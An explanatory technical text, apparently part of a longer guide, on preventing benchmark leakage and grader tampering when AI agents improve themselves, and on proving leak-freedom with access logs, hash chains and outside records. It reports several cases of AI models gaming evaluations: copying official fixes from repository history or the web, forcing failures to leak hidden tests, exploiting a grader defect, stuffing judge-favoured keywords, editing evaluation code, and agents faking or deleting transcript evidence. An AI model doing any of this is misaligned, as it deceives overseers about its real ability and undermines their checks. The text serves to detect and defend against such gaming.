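Only Chen and colleagues let hidden results guide the search while it runs. EvoSkill v2 keeps every new set of skills, so it does not use its validation set to accept or reject them. PROCTOR keeps a prompt change if the score on the *training* cases does not fall. A coordinating agent reads only the overall pass rate on the held-out cases and issues a warning if training performance rises while held-out performance does not.

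An acceptance set inevitably reveals some information, because the proposer finds out whether its change was kept. This makes it harder to seal than a set whose results never reach the proposer. SEAL limits this information to one bit per comparison. Chen and colleagues give their agents an overall score, a score for each benchmark and a pass or fail on general capability, and the agents share results on a leaderboard. The agents learn nothing about one further benchmark, which the researchers use to choose among the leading methods. The researchers then measure the chosen method with a separate behavioral audit.

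Wahi's main evidence that the improvements carry over to new cases comes from 100 cases, with 81 for training and 19 held out. The training score rose by 11.1 points and the held-out score by 10.5, which is only two more passes. Wahi considers such similar gains unlikely to be a coincidence, but repeating an unchanged evaluation typically moved Wahi's results by up to one case. The other held-out sets had four to eight cases, too few to reveal anything but a large failure.

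Chen and colleagues have better evidence that their barrier held. After the runs, an AI monitor checked the records behind all 1,601 methods and found cheating in 39. In 26 cases, the agent resubmitted the same model, hoping for a luckier score. In ten, the training data imitated a benchmark's format, and in eight, the agent tried to mislead the model that reviews proposals, with some cases counted twice. Reading the held-out data was not among these categories. The monitor could have missed cases, especially since it was the same model that powered the agents, Claude Opus 4.8.

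The benchmarks are public and the agents could search the web, so file permissions protected only the evaluator's copies. The design relied on the model that reviewed the code to keep other copies out of the training data. Cutting internet access might have reduced this risk with little effect on performance, since the one run that tested it showed no detectable loss.

### Leak routes

| Route | How the information gets through | Usual remedy |
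|---|---|---|
| Leftover files | Old results or caches remain in the scoring environment | A new environment for each run |
| Repository history | A project's record of changes includes the official fix | Removing later history before scoring |
| Error messages | A crash report quotes hidden inputs or expected outputs | The same message for every failure |
| Evaluation reports | The person or agent who plans the next change reads about failed tasks | Limiting reports to the agreed feedback |
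| Network access | The candidate finds a solution online | Blocking every address that the task doesn't need |
| Pretraining | The model saw the task or its solution during training | New tasks that have never been public |

The first two routes usually come from careless environment setup, and developers can close them before scoring starts. Network access is harder to deal with, as the coding-model company Poolside found in 2026.

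### Poolside's sudden gain

In *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, Adams, Patankar and Martin (2026) describe the training of Laguna M.1, a Poolside model, by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at practice tasks. Over one weekend, its score on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of real software issues, rose by about 20 points to roughly 64%. That would have put it first on the public leaderboard, ahead of much larger models. The team suspected cheating because the model's scores on other benchmarks had not jumped.

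Each SWE-Bench Pro task contains a real software project as it was just before someone fixed an issue. The environments also contained the project's later history, including the fix, and the model had started looking up the fix there. Someone had reported this weakness the year before. The Poolside team removed the later history and found similar problems in several related benchmarks.

When the team read more of the model's attempts, they saw it looking for the original projects on GitHub. Blocking GitHub was awkward because the software that set up and graded the tasks also needed it, and an honest engineer might go there to read the code of a library that the project uses. After the team blocked GitHub, the model searched elsewhere on the web. An explicit instruction not to copy solutions reduced the cheating but did not end it. Adams and colleagues concluded that benchmark design alone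 can't prevent cheating while the agent has network access. They are now developing LLM judges to detect known forms of cheating, and people and AI agents regularly review the model's attempts for new ones.

Their conclusion holds for public tasks that require the internet. The developers of a private acceptance set can instead choose tasks that work offline and install the necessary software before the candidate starts. But the test then measures an agent without web access, which may behave differently from the one that people will use.

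The size of the jump also helped Poolside detect the leak. A leak that added only two points would have looked like ordinary progress, and comparing benchmarks would probably not have revealed it.

Other audits suggest that the behavior is common in some models. ProPakistani's *Claude AI Models Found Using Benchmark Loophole to Get Higher Scores* (2026) reports that the company Datacurve found Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 using the repository history in more than 12% of the SWE-Bench Pro attempts it reviewed. Most other models did not use the history. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, by Jain at the code editor company Cursor, reports that Claude Opus 4.8 Max retrieved the fix in 63% of its successful solutions.

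These percentages aren't directly comparable, since Datacurve counted all reviewed attempts and Jain counted only successes. Jain also relied on an AI agent to classify the solutions. But scores fell sharply after Cursor sealed the history and restricted internet access, which suggests that copying had raised them considerably.

Encrypting answers doesn't fully solve the problem if everything needed to decrypt them is public. The Decoder reported that in Anthropic's tests on BrowseComp, a web research benchmark, Claude Opus 4.6 identified the benchmark and obtained the protected answers. But Anthropic's correction for 11 unintended solutions lowered one of the model's scores by only 0.24 points.

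### Leaks through feedback

Error messages can reveal hidden material even when the files are secure. The agent in the Meta-Agent Challenge exploited this by making its program fail on purpose. Ordinary failures can also leak material by accident, because testing software often prints the expected value next to the one it received. The evaluator can keep these details in a private log and send the proposer the same short message for every failure. PROCTOR restricts even the agent that runs its evaluations, which extracts only the pass rate and never reads individual held-out failures.

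The same information can also leak through a person who reads an evaluation report. Meiklejohn gives the example of a researcher who learns from a held-out test that a classifier often confuses two songs. The researcher studies both songs, adds a feature that captures rhythm and runs the test again. The held-out songs were never in the training data, but they influenced the design. When an agent reads the report before planning the next candidate, the held-out data also influences the design. If a developer of the coding agent notices that it fails the hidden database tasks and suggests working on databases, file permissions can't prevent the leak.

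After such a leak, the examples no longer provide independent evidence about that system or about later versions that build on the same decision. Deleting the report or asking another agent to repeat the test doesn't change this. Meiklejohn adds that the data can still be used for debugging or for an unrelated question. The project therefore keeps a permanent record of each opened evaluation and the candidate it tested. This discipline is difficult for a small project because each opened example leaves fewer fresh ones.

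### What the model already knows

The last route is pretraining, the first stage of an LLM's training, when it learns from huge amounts of text, much of it from the web. If that text included a benchmark's tasks or solutions, which is called contamination, the model may remember them, and isolating it during the test won't help. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark used for both the Darwin Gödel Machine and SICA, as increasingly contaminated. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but later audited it and flagged 27.4% of its 731 public tasks as broken.

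Contamination does less harm to a comparison between two versions than to a claim about either version's ability. If the incumbent and the candidate use the same model, remembered solutions raise both scores, and part of the effect cancels out. But tasks that both versions solve from memory don't show which is better, so if the model remembers 200 of the 500 hidden fixes, only the other 300 tasks provide much evidence. A change that helps the model recall known fixes might also score higher without helping it fix new bugs. When the proposer retrains the model, the comparison can fail completely, because the new training data may contain answers that the incumbent never saw.

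Developers can reduce contamination by writing new tasks and keeping them private, or by using bugs that programmers fixed after the model's training cutoff. Bugs from public projects gradually lose this advantage, since newer models may train on the fixes. Meiklejohn plans to test the music classifier on future concerts, which no current version can have heard. Once a concert's result has influenced the design, that concert is no longer independent evidence about later versions.

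## How is a grader frozen, and when should it change?

A sealed acceptance set can still produce wrong decisions if the grader changes between comparisons. Developers therefore freeze the grader, meaning the proposer can't change it and it stays identical for a stated period. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) describes a loop in which that period is one round. At the start of each round, the developers fix the tasks, environment version, random seeds, budgets and evaluation protocol. They then compare each candidate with a frozen parent under the same seeds and budgets.

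### Everything that affects a score

The grading script is only one part of a grader. In the running example, suppose an LLM judge also reads every repair that passes its tests and rejects those with unreadable code. The score then depends on at least ten things. The table's last column shows the first few digits of a made-up fingerprint for each.

| Part | In the running example | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
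| Grading code | The script that runs the tests and counts successes | 7c1e09ab… |
| Test data | The 500 bugs and their tests | e0527f3d… |
| Rubric | The written definition of readable code | 19b8c4d6… |
| Judge prompt | The judge's instructions and answer format | a34f6610… |
| Judge model version | The exact name and date of the model | 5d90e7c2… |
| Decoding settings | Temperature and maximum answer length | 08bb31fe… |
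| Random seeds | Numbers that fix the task order and other random choices | c6721a95… |
| Dependencies | Exact versions of the testing libraries | 4ea8d053… |
| Container image | The packaged operating system and files for the tests | f217b88c… |
| Resource limits | Processor, memory, time and network access | 93d40c7e… |

Even the seemingly routine items in the last three rows can change verdicts. Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*, reran 1,929 recorded evaluations from the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive. In 16 cases (0.83%), rebuilding the container images changed the majority verdict across three runs. In 23 cases, all six reruns on the original machine contradicted the archived verdict, but seven of these disagreements disappeared on a second machine.

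None of this changed which agent ranked first, because the winner had solved 100 of 200 tasks and the runner-up 87. At the same rate, rebuilding the images would change about four verdicts per version on 500 tasks. That couldn't reverse the file-viewing tool's lead of 12 tasks but could reverse a lead of three. Ding and colleagues also kept the recorded search history fixed. In a live run, a changed verdict in an early round could affect which versions get descendants, an effect that rerunning old evaluations can't measure.

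Two graders can also share a benchmark's name. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page reports scores on 484 of the 500 tasks, the ones that the organisation validated on its own infrastructure. In February 2026, Epoch AI also made major changes to the software it runs around the models, so scores from before and after those changes come from different tests.

### Hashing the grader

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint, called a hash. SHA-256, a common choice, produces a hash of 64 hexadecimal digits. The same file always gives the same hash, and even a tiny edit gives a very different one. For example, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so a proposer can't edit the grading script without changing its hash.

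To freeze the whole grader, the developers hash each part and write the names and hashes into a list called a manifest, like the small one in the table above. They then hash the manifest, which gives a single evaluator hash that changes if any part changes. Before the run, they publish this hash somewhere that neither they nor the agent can change it without being noticed.

Before each decision, a program outside the agent's reach recomputes the hashes from the grader's current files. If the evaluator hash matches the published one, the decision goes ahead. If it doesn't, the program stops the loop and the developers compare the published and recomputed hashes line by line. They might find that only the dependencies differ, because someone updated a testing library.

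Publishing a hash doesn't reveal the hidden tasks unless someone can guess their exact contents. Short entries are easier to guess. For example, anyone could recover a seed between 1 and 1,000 from its hash by trying all thousand values. Adding a long random string to such an entry before hashing it prevents this.

Ding and colleagues sealed their protocol, code and inputs before collecting their main data by uploading them to a version-control system, which identifies each saved version by a hash. *Recursive Code Evolution for Task-Oriented Semantic Communications* (2026) describes a search that checks the SHA-256 hashes of the evaluator, training program, data lists, selection rule and budget limits before each generation and again after the agent makes its proposals.

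### What a match leaves open

A matching hash proves that the files are unchanged, but not that the computer ran those files. The checking program might hash the script in one folder while the grader loads an edited copy from another, or the candidate's code might alter the script's functions in memory after the check. Ruling out these cases requires other evidence, such as access logs or hardware attestation.

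A candidate can also cheat without changing the grader. In the communications study, an agent writes programs that send data over a noisy channel to a receiver, which classifies it. A cheating program could save the data where the receiver can read it directly, and every hash would still match. The system therefore runs a second test that replaces the received signal with noise. A receiver that still classifies well must be getting information some other way. With ten classes, the limit is 50% accuracy on noise, which is generous because guessing would give about 10%.

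A judge model hosted by another company is hard to freeze, because developers can hash its name and settings but not its weights. The company could change the model, or the software that runs it, without changing the name. Developers who run an open-weight judge on their own machines can hash its weights, but they may have to settle for a weaker judge.

Developers can also test a hosted judge for drift. Suppose they keep 200 old repairs with the judge's original verdicts and have the judge grade them again before each decision. If an unchanged judge gives a different verdict 3% of the time, about six verdicts will differ, give or take two or three. Fifteen differences would be strong evidence that the judge had changed. But a change that affected only 1% of verdicts would add about two differences, and the developers would probably miss it.

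It's safer to have the judge regrade the incumbent in the same session as the candidate, with their repairs in mixed order. Any drift since the previous round then affects both versions, so the comparison within the round stays fair. However, the developers can no longer compare scores from different rounds.

### Errors that freezing preserves

A hash also can't show whether the grader was correct when it was frozen. If it wasn't, freezing it lets the proposer exploit the same error in every round. Zhang and colleagues reported objective hacking in the Darwin Gödel Machine, where an agent raised its score without achieving the intended goal.

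Huang and colleagues report that the evolver in an earlier version of their skill-writing system found and exploited a defect in the official grader for SpreadsheetBench v2. A spreadsheet file stores each formula with the value it last produced. The grader compared these stored values with the expected ones and never recalculated the formulas. The evolver wrote a skill that told the agent to repair a formula's text but never recalculate it, so the stored value did not depend on whether the repair worked.

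An evaluator hash would have matched throughout, and hiding the validation and test tasks would not have helped. Huang and colleagues now recalculate every formula before comparing answers, and they count a failed recalculation as a fault in the grader instead of a wrong answer. They argue that developers need to check the grader before a run, because an optimizer may find any fault they miss.

Even extensive checking can leave many errors. In 2024, three experts reviewed each of 1,699 coding problems to select the 500 in SWE-bench Verified. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of those 500, which its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each of these problems, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them.

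- In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that the description didn't specify. One test file imports a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct repair that uses any other name fails.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't request. One problem describes a single bug in a mathematics library, but its tests cover three.
- The remaining 5.1% had other flaws.

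OpenAI audited problems that its model often failed, so the 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 or so flawed problems it found are about 16% of the 500, and the unaudited problems may include more.

A flawed task that both the incumbent and the candidate fail doesn't help compare them. A task that a model can pass by remembering the official fix is a bigger problem, because recall alone can decide the comparison. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI's reviewers considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it had recalled the parameter from the project's release notes.

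An audit of failed tasks is unlikely to find tests that accept wrong answers. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI's later audit of SWE-Bench Pro, looked for them. On 9.4% of the tasks, the engineers' most common verdict was that the tests covered too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete repair could pass. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. A proposer can exploit these weak tests repeatedly, whereas a test that nobody can pass only wastes a task.

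Freezing a grader can create errors. Cutting off the network keeps outside changes from affecting the grader, but a correct repair may then fail because it needs a library that the container lacks. Ding and colleagues studied this on 11 tasks that they chose because the problem was likely there. They gave the grader the libraries that the official solutions use, and all 11 official solutions passed. But when they tried 15 other repairs that the benchmark had accepted, six failed. All six passed once the researchers added the missing libraries.

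The way the researchers chose the tasks makes the rate of six in 15 atypical. In a broader sample, all 59 accepted repairs in the Go programming language passed without network access, though the true failure rate could still be as high as about 5%. A standard check on graders is to confirm that the official solution passes and an empty one fails. The 11 tasks show that a grader can pass this check and still reject other correct solutions.

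### Judge models as graders

An LLM judge can have all of these problems as well as biases of its own. Wahi used one to rate code repositories from 1 to 5, and had another LLM rewrite the judge's prompt to bring its ratings closer to reference scores. One rewrite replaced the rubric with a placeholder. The judge's answers no longer contained ratings, so the grading program filled in a 3 for every repository. The reference scores were closer to 3 than to the judge's usual 4s and 5s, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the system promoted the broken prompt.

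Small changes to a judge can matter too. When Wahi asked for the reasons before the score instead of after it, with the same rubric, exact agreement with the reference scores rose from 23 of 54 repositories (42.6%) to 28 (51.9%). Each version had only one run, and a model had supplied the reference scores for 39 of the repositories, so the true effect could be much smaller. Still, a shift of this size could easily change which candidate wins, so the manifest should include the answer format.

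A frozen judge can become less useful because the optimizer learns what the judge rewards. In one of Wahi's loops, a judge compared an agent's explanations with those of human reviewers. The optimizer detected that the judge favoured certain keywords and instructed the agent to use them in every explanation. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent was no better at finding faults in contracts.

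Wrong labels can do similar damage. A program that imported human reviews changed some "violation" labels to "no violation", an error that hashing the labels would have preserved. The loop then treated the agent's correct warnings about missing tax clauses as mistakes and deleted the rules that produced them.

Wahi limits the LLM reviewer's authority by requiring every change to pass simple mechanical checks that the reviewer can't override. PROCTOR also has a rule that the training score must not fall. Over about fifty rounds, this rule reversed six changes that the reviewer had approved, including one that cut a pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. The protection is weaker on Wahi's free-form contract tasks, where the pass rate also comes from an LLM judge.

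### Checking a grader before the run

Developers can look for defects by attacking the grader themselves. *BOXBOX* (2026), which describes a system for making software run faster, has testers submit hard-coded answers and unfinished work. They also try to modify the verifier (the program that grades the work) or read leaked data. An attack counts only if an invalid program reaches the final verifier. After fixing a weakness, the testers repeat the attack and record the new verdict. A person then decides whether to publish the exact container image.

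AI systems reduce the human work these checks require. In the SWE-Bench Pro audit, an automated filter flagged 286 of 731 tasks. AI agents then ran the tests on those tasks and examined failed attempts, and a researcher made the final decision, identifying 200 tasks as broken. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken, so the AI-assisted review was useful but missed some problems.

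Developers need to test a judge model on labelled examples that they didn't use to write its prompt. Wahi's judge exactly matched the human scores on 80% of the 15 code directories used for tuning, but it matched only 51.9% of the reference scores on the full set of 54. A developer who checked only those 15 would have trusted the judge far too much.

### Replacing the grader at checkpoints

Some grader defects will appear only after the loop has started, so developers need a way to change the grader and still compare versions. Suppose they correct tests that rejected valid repairs. The incumbent scored 350 under the old grader and would score 380 under the new one, but nobody rescores it. The next candidate is slightly worse and scores 370 under the new grader. That beats the recorded 350, so the loop wrongly promotes it. To prevent this, the developers have to rescore the incumbent under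 the new grader before comparing it with any candidate.

When developers change the tests, they can often rescore the incumbent agent with little compute by running the new tests on its saved repairs. If they also change the task descriptions or the agent's time limits, the incumbent has to attempt the tasks again.

Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues describe a more general scheme in a July 2026 article on the Red Queen Gödel Machine, their system that evolves agents and evaluators together. The search is divided into epochs. Within each epoch, the same frozen evaluator assesses every agent. The search also produces new evaluators, but they can replace the current one only at a checkpoint between epochs.

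At the checkpoint, the current evaluator and its challengers are tested on the anchor, a fixed set of held-out examples with known answers, such as the labelled patches for the code reviewer. Each evaluator's score is a low percentile of the Beta(1 + *S*, 1 + *F*) distribution, where *S* is its number of right answers and *F* its number of wrong ones. This distribution describes how plausible each possible accuracy is, so a low percentile is a cautious estimate of the evaluator's accuracy. The evaluator with the highest score wins, and the current evaluator wins ties.

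With the 5th percentile, for example, an evaluator that gets 80 of 100 examples right scores about 0.73. A challenger that gets 9 of 10 right has a higher raw accuracy but scores only 0.64, so the current evaluator stays. If the challenger got 90 of 100 right, it would score 0.84 and replace the current evaluator.

This rule prevents promotions based on very few examples, but a challenger can still win by luck. When both evaluators have answered 100 questions, a challenger with 81 right beats one with 80. Iacob and colleagues prove only that if every estimate is within η of the evaluator's true score on the anchor, the replacement is at most 2η worse than the old evaluator. With errors of up to 3 points, the replacement's true score could therefore be as much as 6 points lower.

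After the evaluator is replaced, the system erases every score that depended on the old one. It keeps the agents and their saved outputs, and the new evaluator grades those outputs when the search returns to them. In a control run that kept the old scores, the ranking of agents hardly changed after a replacement, with a rank correlation of at least 0.90. With erasure, the correlation settled well below 1. This shows that old scores can prevent a new evaluator from having much influence, but not that the new ranking is better, which depends on the new evaluator's quality.

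Rescoring takes a lot of compute, so the checkpoints become rarer as the run goes on. If each checkpoint comes after twice as many evaluations as the last, a run of 1,000 evaluations has checkpoints after 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512. Even if every checkpoint led to rescoring all earlier records, there would be 1,023 rescorings in total. Rescoring everything after each evaluation would take about 500,000.

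Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that evaluators chosen this way can improve only in ways that the known answers can measure. *Veritas* (2026) describes a system with the same limit. It writes graders for agent tasks, and accepts an edit to itself only if the edit raises average agreement with official labels without getting worse on any benchmark. One of its four benchmarks is SWE-bench Verified. If the official tests reject correct repairs, a grader that accepts them will agree less with the labels, so the rule could reject an edit that made the grader more accurate.

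Sometimes developers add a criterion that the anchor lacks. In Iacob and colleagues' fixed-evaluator baseline, the reviewer accepted AI-written papers up to 1.91 times as often as human ones. In the Red Queen Gödel Machine, they therefore also rewarded new reviewers for rejecting AI-written papers that the old reviewer had accepted. The resulting reviewer treated both kinds of paper about equally, but it agreed with the known decisions less often than the baseline reviewer did. That may be a good trade, but the added criterion changes the search's objective, and developers should record it as a new objective rather than a correction.

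### Stability or repair?

Changing a grader often makes it hard to tell whether the agent is improving, but never changing it gives the proposer unlimited time to exploit its errors. How long a grader fix can wait depends on the kind of error. A test that rejects every repair can usually stay until the next checkpoint, because it affects both versions equally. The run should stop immediately for a defect like the one in the spreadsheet grader, since each further promotion could build on it.

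After such a stop, the developers should rescore the saved versions as well as the incumbent. The incumbent may have won by exploiting the defect, and an older version may score higher under the repaired grader. The developers should then restart from the best version with a new manifest.

Developers also need to avoid choosing repairs that favour one version. If they examine only the tasks that a promising candidate failed, they'll find tests that were too strict and miss those that were too easy, so most repairs will raise the candidate's score. A fairer audit draws tasks at random, includes both successes and failures, and hides from reviewers which version produced each answer. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* adds that developers should test any change to the evaluator on an independent set of tasks.

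Scores from different epochs still can't show how much the system improved overall. Iacob and colleagues had no fixed benchmark for their paper-writing agents, so after the search they had the same outside reviewers judge the best writer from each epoch. The coding agent's developers could likewise run its first and last versions on the final audit set and score both with the same grader.

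## What can access logs prove about leakage?

After a run, the developers of the coding agent may want to claim that the proposer learned nothing about the acceptance set except the permitted feedback. The obvious evidence is an access log, which records when each process read a protected file or called an evaluation service. A single log entry can disprove the claim, but proving it would require ruling out leaks through every process, file and message in the run.

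According to *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026), a checkable claim must specify a policy, the actions and period the claim covers, the records that would settle it, who writes each record, and a rule for reaching a verdict, all before anyone looks at the evidence. If the records establish even one violation, they contradict the claim. If they cover every relevant action and every action complied, they support it. Otherwise the claim is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record.

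Zhao's main example is a firm that claims a person approves every external email its AI agent sends. The firm's mail gateway logs a delivery that has no matching approval in the complete approval log. That one email contradicts the claim, even if the firm has lost other records. To support the claim, an auditor would have to match every delivery to an approval.

The claim about the acceptance set is harder to support, because hidden information doesn't have to pass through any one gateway. A developer might mention a failed task in conversation, or the model might have seen the task in pretraining. Logs also don't show whether the model learned anything from what it accessed. *EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026), a framework for testing agents in software that changes while they work, separates serving a page, delivering it to the model and the model understanding it, and can log only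 the first two. Similarly, a search tool could scan a hidden test file without showing the text to the model.

Access logs can therefore contradict the broad claim but can't fully support it. They may support a narrower claim about access, such as "from 5 to 9 October, no process under the proposer's account received any content from the 500 task folders, and the proposer received one word of feedback per round".

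| Record | Writer | What would contradict the narrow claim | What the record can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| File-access log | The evaluation server's operating system | A read by the proposer's account that returned data | Copies on other machines |
| Network log | A gateway outside the candidate's container | A hidden test sent to a place the proposer can read | The content of encrypted traffic |
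| Feedback log | The program that applies the acceptance rule | A message longer than the agreed word | Hints passed on by people |
| Transcript | The agent's own software | A quotation from a hidden test | Anything the software left out |

The feedback log is the easiest to check. If the developers agreed to return only "accepted" or "rejected", which both have eight letters, any longer message contains something extra.

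### A useful entry, and what to compare it with

An entry such as "test file opened at 14:02" is of little use, because the grader has to open the test files in every evaluation. Entries need enough detail for an auditor to match each read to an evaluation that the developers authorised.

| Field | Example | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 5 October, 14:02:11 UTC | Which round the read belongs to |
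| Process and account | Process 4471, account `evaluator` | Whether the reader had permission |
| File or service | Tests for hidden task 212 | What the reader asked for |
| Outcome and bytes returned | Allowed, 18,204 bytes | Whether any content came back |
| Candidate hash | b81d77e0… | Which version was being scored |
| Evaluator hash | 3fa09c12… | Whether the frozen grader was in use |
| Evaluation number | 37 | Which authorisation to match it with |

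Suppose the developers authorised ten evaluations in one day, and each should open all 500 test files once. The log should contain 5,000 reads, but it contains 5,503.

| Account | Candidate | Test files opened | What the auditor finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| `evaluator` | Nine candidates | 4,500 | One authorised evaluation each |
| `evaluator` | The tenth candidate | 1,000 | Two evaluations, one of them authorised |
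| `proposer` | None | 3 | Two refused attempts, and one read that returned 18,204 bytes |

The last row contradicts the narrow claim, because the proposer's account received the contents of a hidden test. The extra 500 reads are less clear, because the grader may have crashed and restarted, in which case nothing leaked. But if the proposer learned both results, it received more feedback than the developers had agreed to, and the candidate had a second chance at a lucky score.

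The auditor has to match individual evaluations to reads, in both directions, because the log would still contain 5,000 reads if someone ran an unauthorised evaluation in place of an authorised one. Reads without an authorisation may be leaks. An authorised evaluation with no reads is also suspicious, because its score must have come from somewhere other than the tests. Zhao recommends the same two-way comparison between any agent's log and a record that the agent doesn't write. Here, the acceptance program should write the list of authorisations and the operating system should write the access log.

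These entries cover only the test files. The candidate is allowed to read the bug descriptions, so for those the developers need to check whether the text left the scoring environment. That also requires records of outgoing connections and of any files the candidate wrote to storage that survives the evaluation.

### Who should write the log?

Most agents already produce a transcript of their messages and commands, and reading it takes less work than building a separate log. But as Zheng, Di and colleagues (2026) explain in *BenchShield*, a transcript often isn't enough because it doesn't include events on the host computer, such as which files the grader received or where the final score was read from. The paper's system records these events from outside the agent's container and then decides whether a run used a forbidden route. It was right in 96% of cases, compared with 36% for a detector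 that read only transcripts.

BenchShield has a separate verdict for when a task offers a way to cheat but there is no evidence that the agent used it. One task asked agents to work out which records belonged to the same customer. One agent solved it from the supplied data, and another downloaded the hidden labels from a public repository. Both got full marks, so only evidence about each run could distinguish them. If that evidence is missing or contradictory, the verdict is "Inconclusive", much like Zhao's "undecidable".

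Even BenchShield relies partly on the agent's software. Its recorder can't capture commands run inside the container, so it reconstructs them from the agent's tool-call messages. It also can't determine from a network address whether a downloaded file contains answers, so LLM auditors judge that.

*RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) combines access logs with two other kinds of evidence. Its agents edit programs that train machine-learning models. The system logs every file read and write, checks the hash of the evaluation script, and compares the score from the agent's copy of the script with the score from a clean copy. In 120 scripted attacks per setting on each of two models, locking the grader stopped all tampering and blocking reads of test data stopped all leakage, but neither defence stopped any attacks of the other kind. Using both defences stopped all attacks of both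 kinds.

When the agents worked without an attack script, they changed the evaluation code in half of the runs, and the log contained no attempts to read test data during training. The lack of logged attempts is weak evidence because the logging code ran inside the training process and could miss reads by any separate program that the process started. The models were also small, with about 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, and stronger agents may behave differently. The figure of one half is hard to interpret too, because two agent designs each supplied half of the runs, so one design might have changed the evaluation code every time and the other never.

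Comparing scores can't replace the access log. In 11 of 240 control runs where the agent changed nothing, the reported score differed from the trusted one. Atinafu and Cohen count such cases as inconclusive. An agent can also look at hidden data and still produce a correct solution. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) therefore reports correctness and cheating separately. It logs every command, read and write, and classifies each run by applying fixed rules to the whole log.

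### Making the log hard to rewrite

Anyone who can edit an access log can remove entries that contradict a claim. This is a practical worry because METR and Redwood Research, which investigated a 2026 attack on the company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, documented attempts by agents to fake, edit or delete transcript evidence.

A hash chain makes such edits easier to detect. The system computes a hash of the first entry, *h*<sub>1</sub> = H(*e*<sub>1</sub>). For each later entry, it joins the previous hash to the new entry and hashes the result:

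*h*<sub>n</sub> = H(*h*<sub>n−1</sub> ‖ *e*<sub>n</sub>).

Each hash therefore depends on every entry before it. Suppose the proposer's successful read is entry 4,812 of the 5,503. If someone deletes it, the next entry no longer matches its stored hash. But a person who controls the log can recompute the remaining 691 hashes in a fraction of a second, and the altered chain will pass every check.

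To prevent this, the developers regularly send the latest hash to someone who will keep it and whom they don't control. This is called anchoring. Brömme (2026), in *A Black Box for Agentic Processes*, describes the procedure for agent logs:

1. Capture the event.
2. Convert it to a standard format, because the same fields in a different order would give a different hash.
3. Hash it, together with the previous entry's hash if the log is a chain.
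4. Anchor the hash with an outside timestamping service, a public log or a blockchain.
5. Keep a certificate that connects the entry to its anchor.
6. Later, hash the stored entry again and compare.

An anchor proves that a log entry existed by the time it was anchored, but not when the event happened or whether the entry describes it truthfully. If the developers anchor the chain once an hour, someone could still rewrite any entries added since the last anchor. An entry that nobody has captured can't be recovered.

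Systems usually combine many entries in a Merkle tree because anchoring each one separately would be slow. They hash each entry, then keep hashing the results in pairs until one hash, the root, remains. Anchoring the root protects every entry below it. To prove that an entry belongs to the tree, the log's keeper supplies one neighbouring hash for each level, about 13 for a log of 5,503 entries. An outside auditor can check that entry without seeing the others, which is useful when entries name hidden tasks.

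Append-only transparency logs apply this method in public. The best-known ones record the certificates that identify websites. Each time a log grows, its operator publishes a new root and a short proof that the new tree contains the old one unchanged. A dishonest operator could still show one version of the log to the developers and another to the auditor. Independent witnesses guard against this by recording the roots they receive, which exposes conflicting versions.

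### When an intact log is missing an entry

Hash chains and anchors protect a log's integrity, meaning that nobody has altered the entries since someone recorded them. Zhao gives a short proof that integrity, however strong, cannot guarantee completeness, which requires an entry for every relevant event.

For the coding agent, the proof compares two possible histories. The proposer never opens a hidden test in the first, but in the second it opens one through a backup folder that the log doesn't cover. Everything else is the same, so the two logs are identical, with the same hashes, signatures and anchors. Any rule based on the log alone must therefore return the same verdict for both histories. That verdict can only be "undecidable", because "supported" would be wrong in the second history and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first. More generally, by Zhao's corollary, no reliable rule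 can find the claim supported if a violation could happen without changing any of the independent records.

The corollary holds even if no one lies, but it doesn't establish how often logs are incomplete in practice. On that question, Zhao cites an experiment in which an outside log detected all 28 omissions and fabrications, while a hash chain that an agent's software kept over its own log detected none.

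In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) modified the harness of aider, a coding agent, so that it wrote false records as it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in the other 14 it added a sentence the model had never written. The harness then hashed these false records, so the hash chain verified every time. This result was certain from the start, because verification only checks whether records have changed since they were hashed.

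For the outside log, a proxy recorded every message between the harness and the model, and the sandbox recorded every process started and file changed. The researchers compared these records with the harness's own record in both directions and found the missing replies and the invented sentences. The 28 cases were easy because the researchers had created the false records themselves and knew what to look for. In a stricter test, they fixed all their comparison rules before running three harnesses with a different company's model. The comparison found 64 of 66 alterations, and the check for invented or changed text raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records.

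The outside log also revealed unplanned omissions. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent several in one reply, or a call with an invalid argument, SWE-agent rejected the reply and saved neither it nor the rejection. This affected 19 of SWE-agent's 28 runs with the third company's model, and the saved records showed no sign of a gap.

Without a second record to compare against, careful reading doesn't reliably reveal that a record was altered. Dai and colleagues altered one item in each of 115 records and asked LLMs and human readers to identify the altered copies. The LLM that best distinguished altered copies from originals flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the originals. Human readers, by majority vote, flagged 37% of the altered copies and 10% of the originals.

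They also surveyed sixteen agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the framework. Three keep an append-only log, but the framework writes it itself, and the other thirteen keep no comparable record. An LLM made these judgements from the source code, and a second LLM agreed on 15 of the 16. No human checked this finding, so it is less certain than the experimental results.

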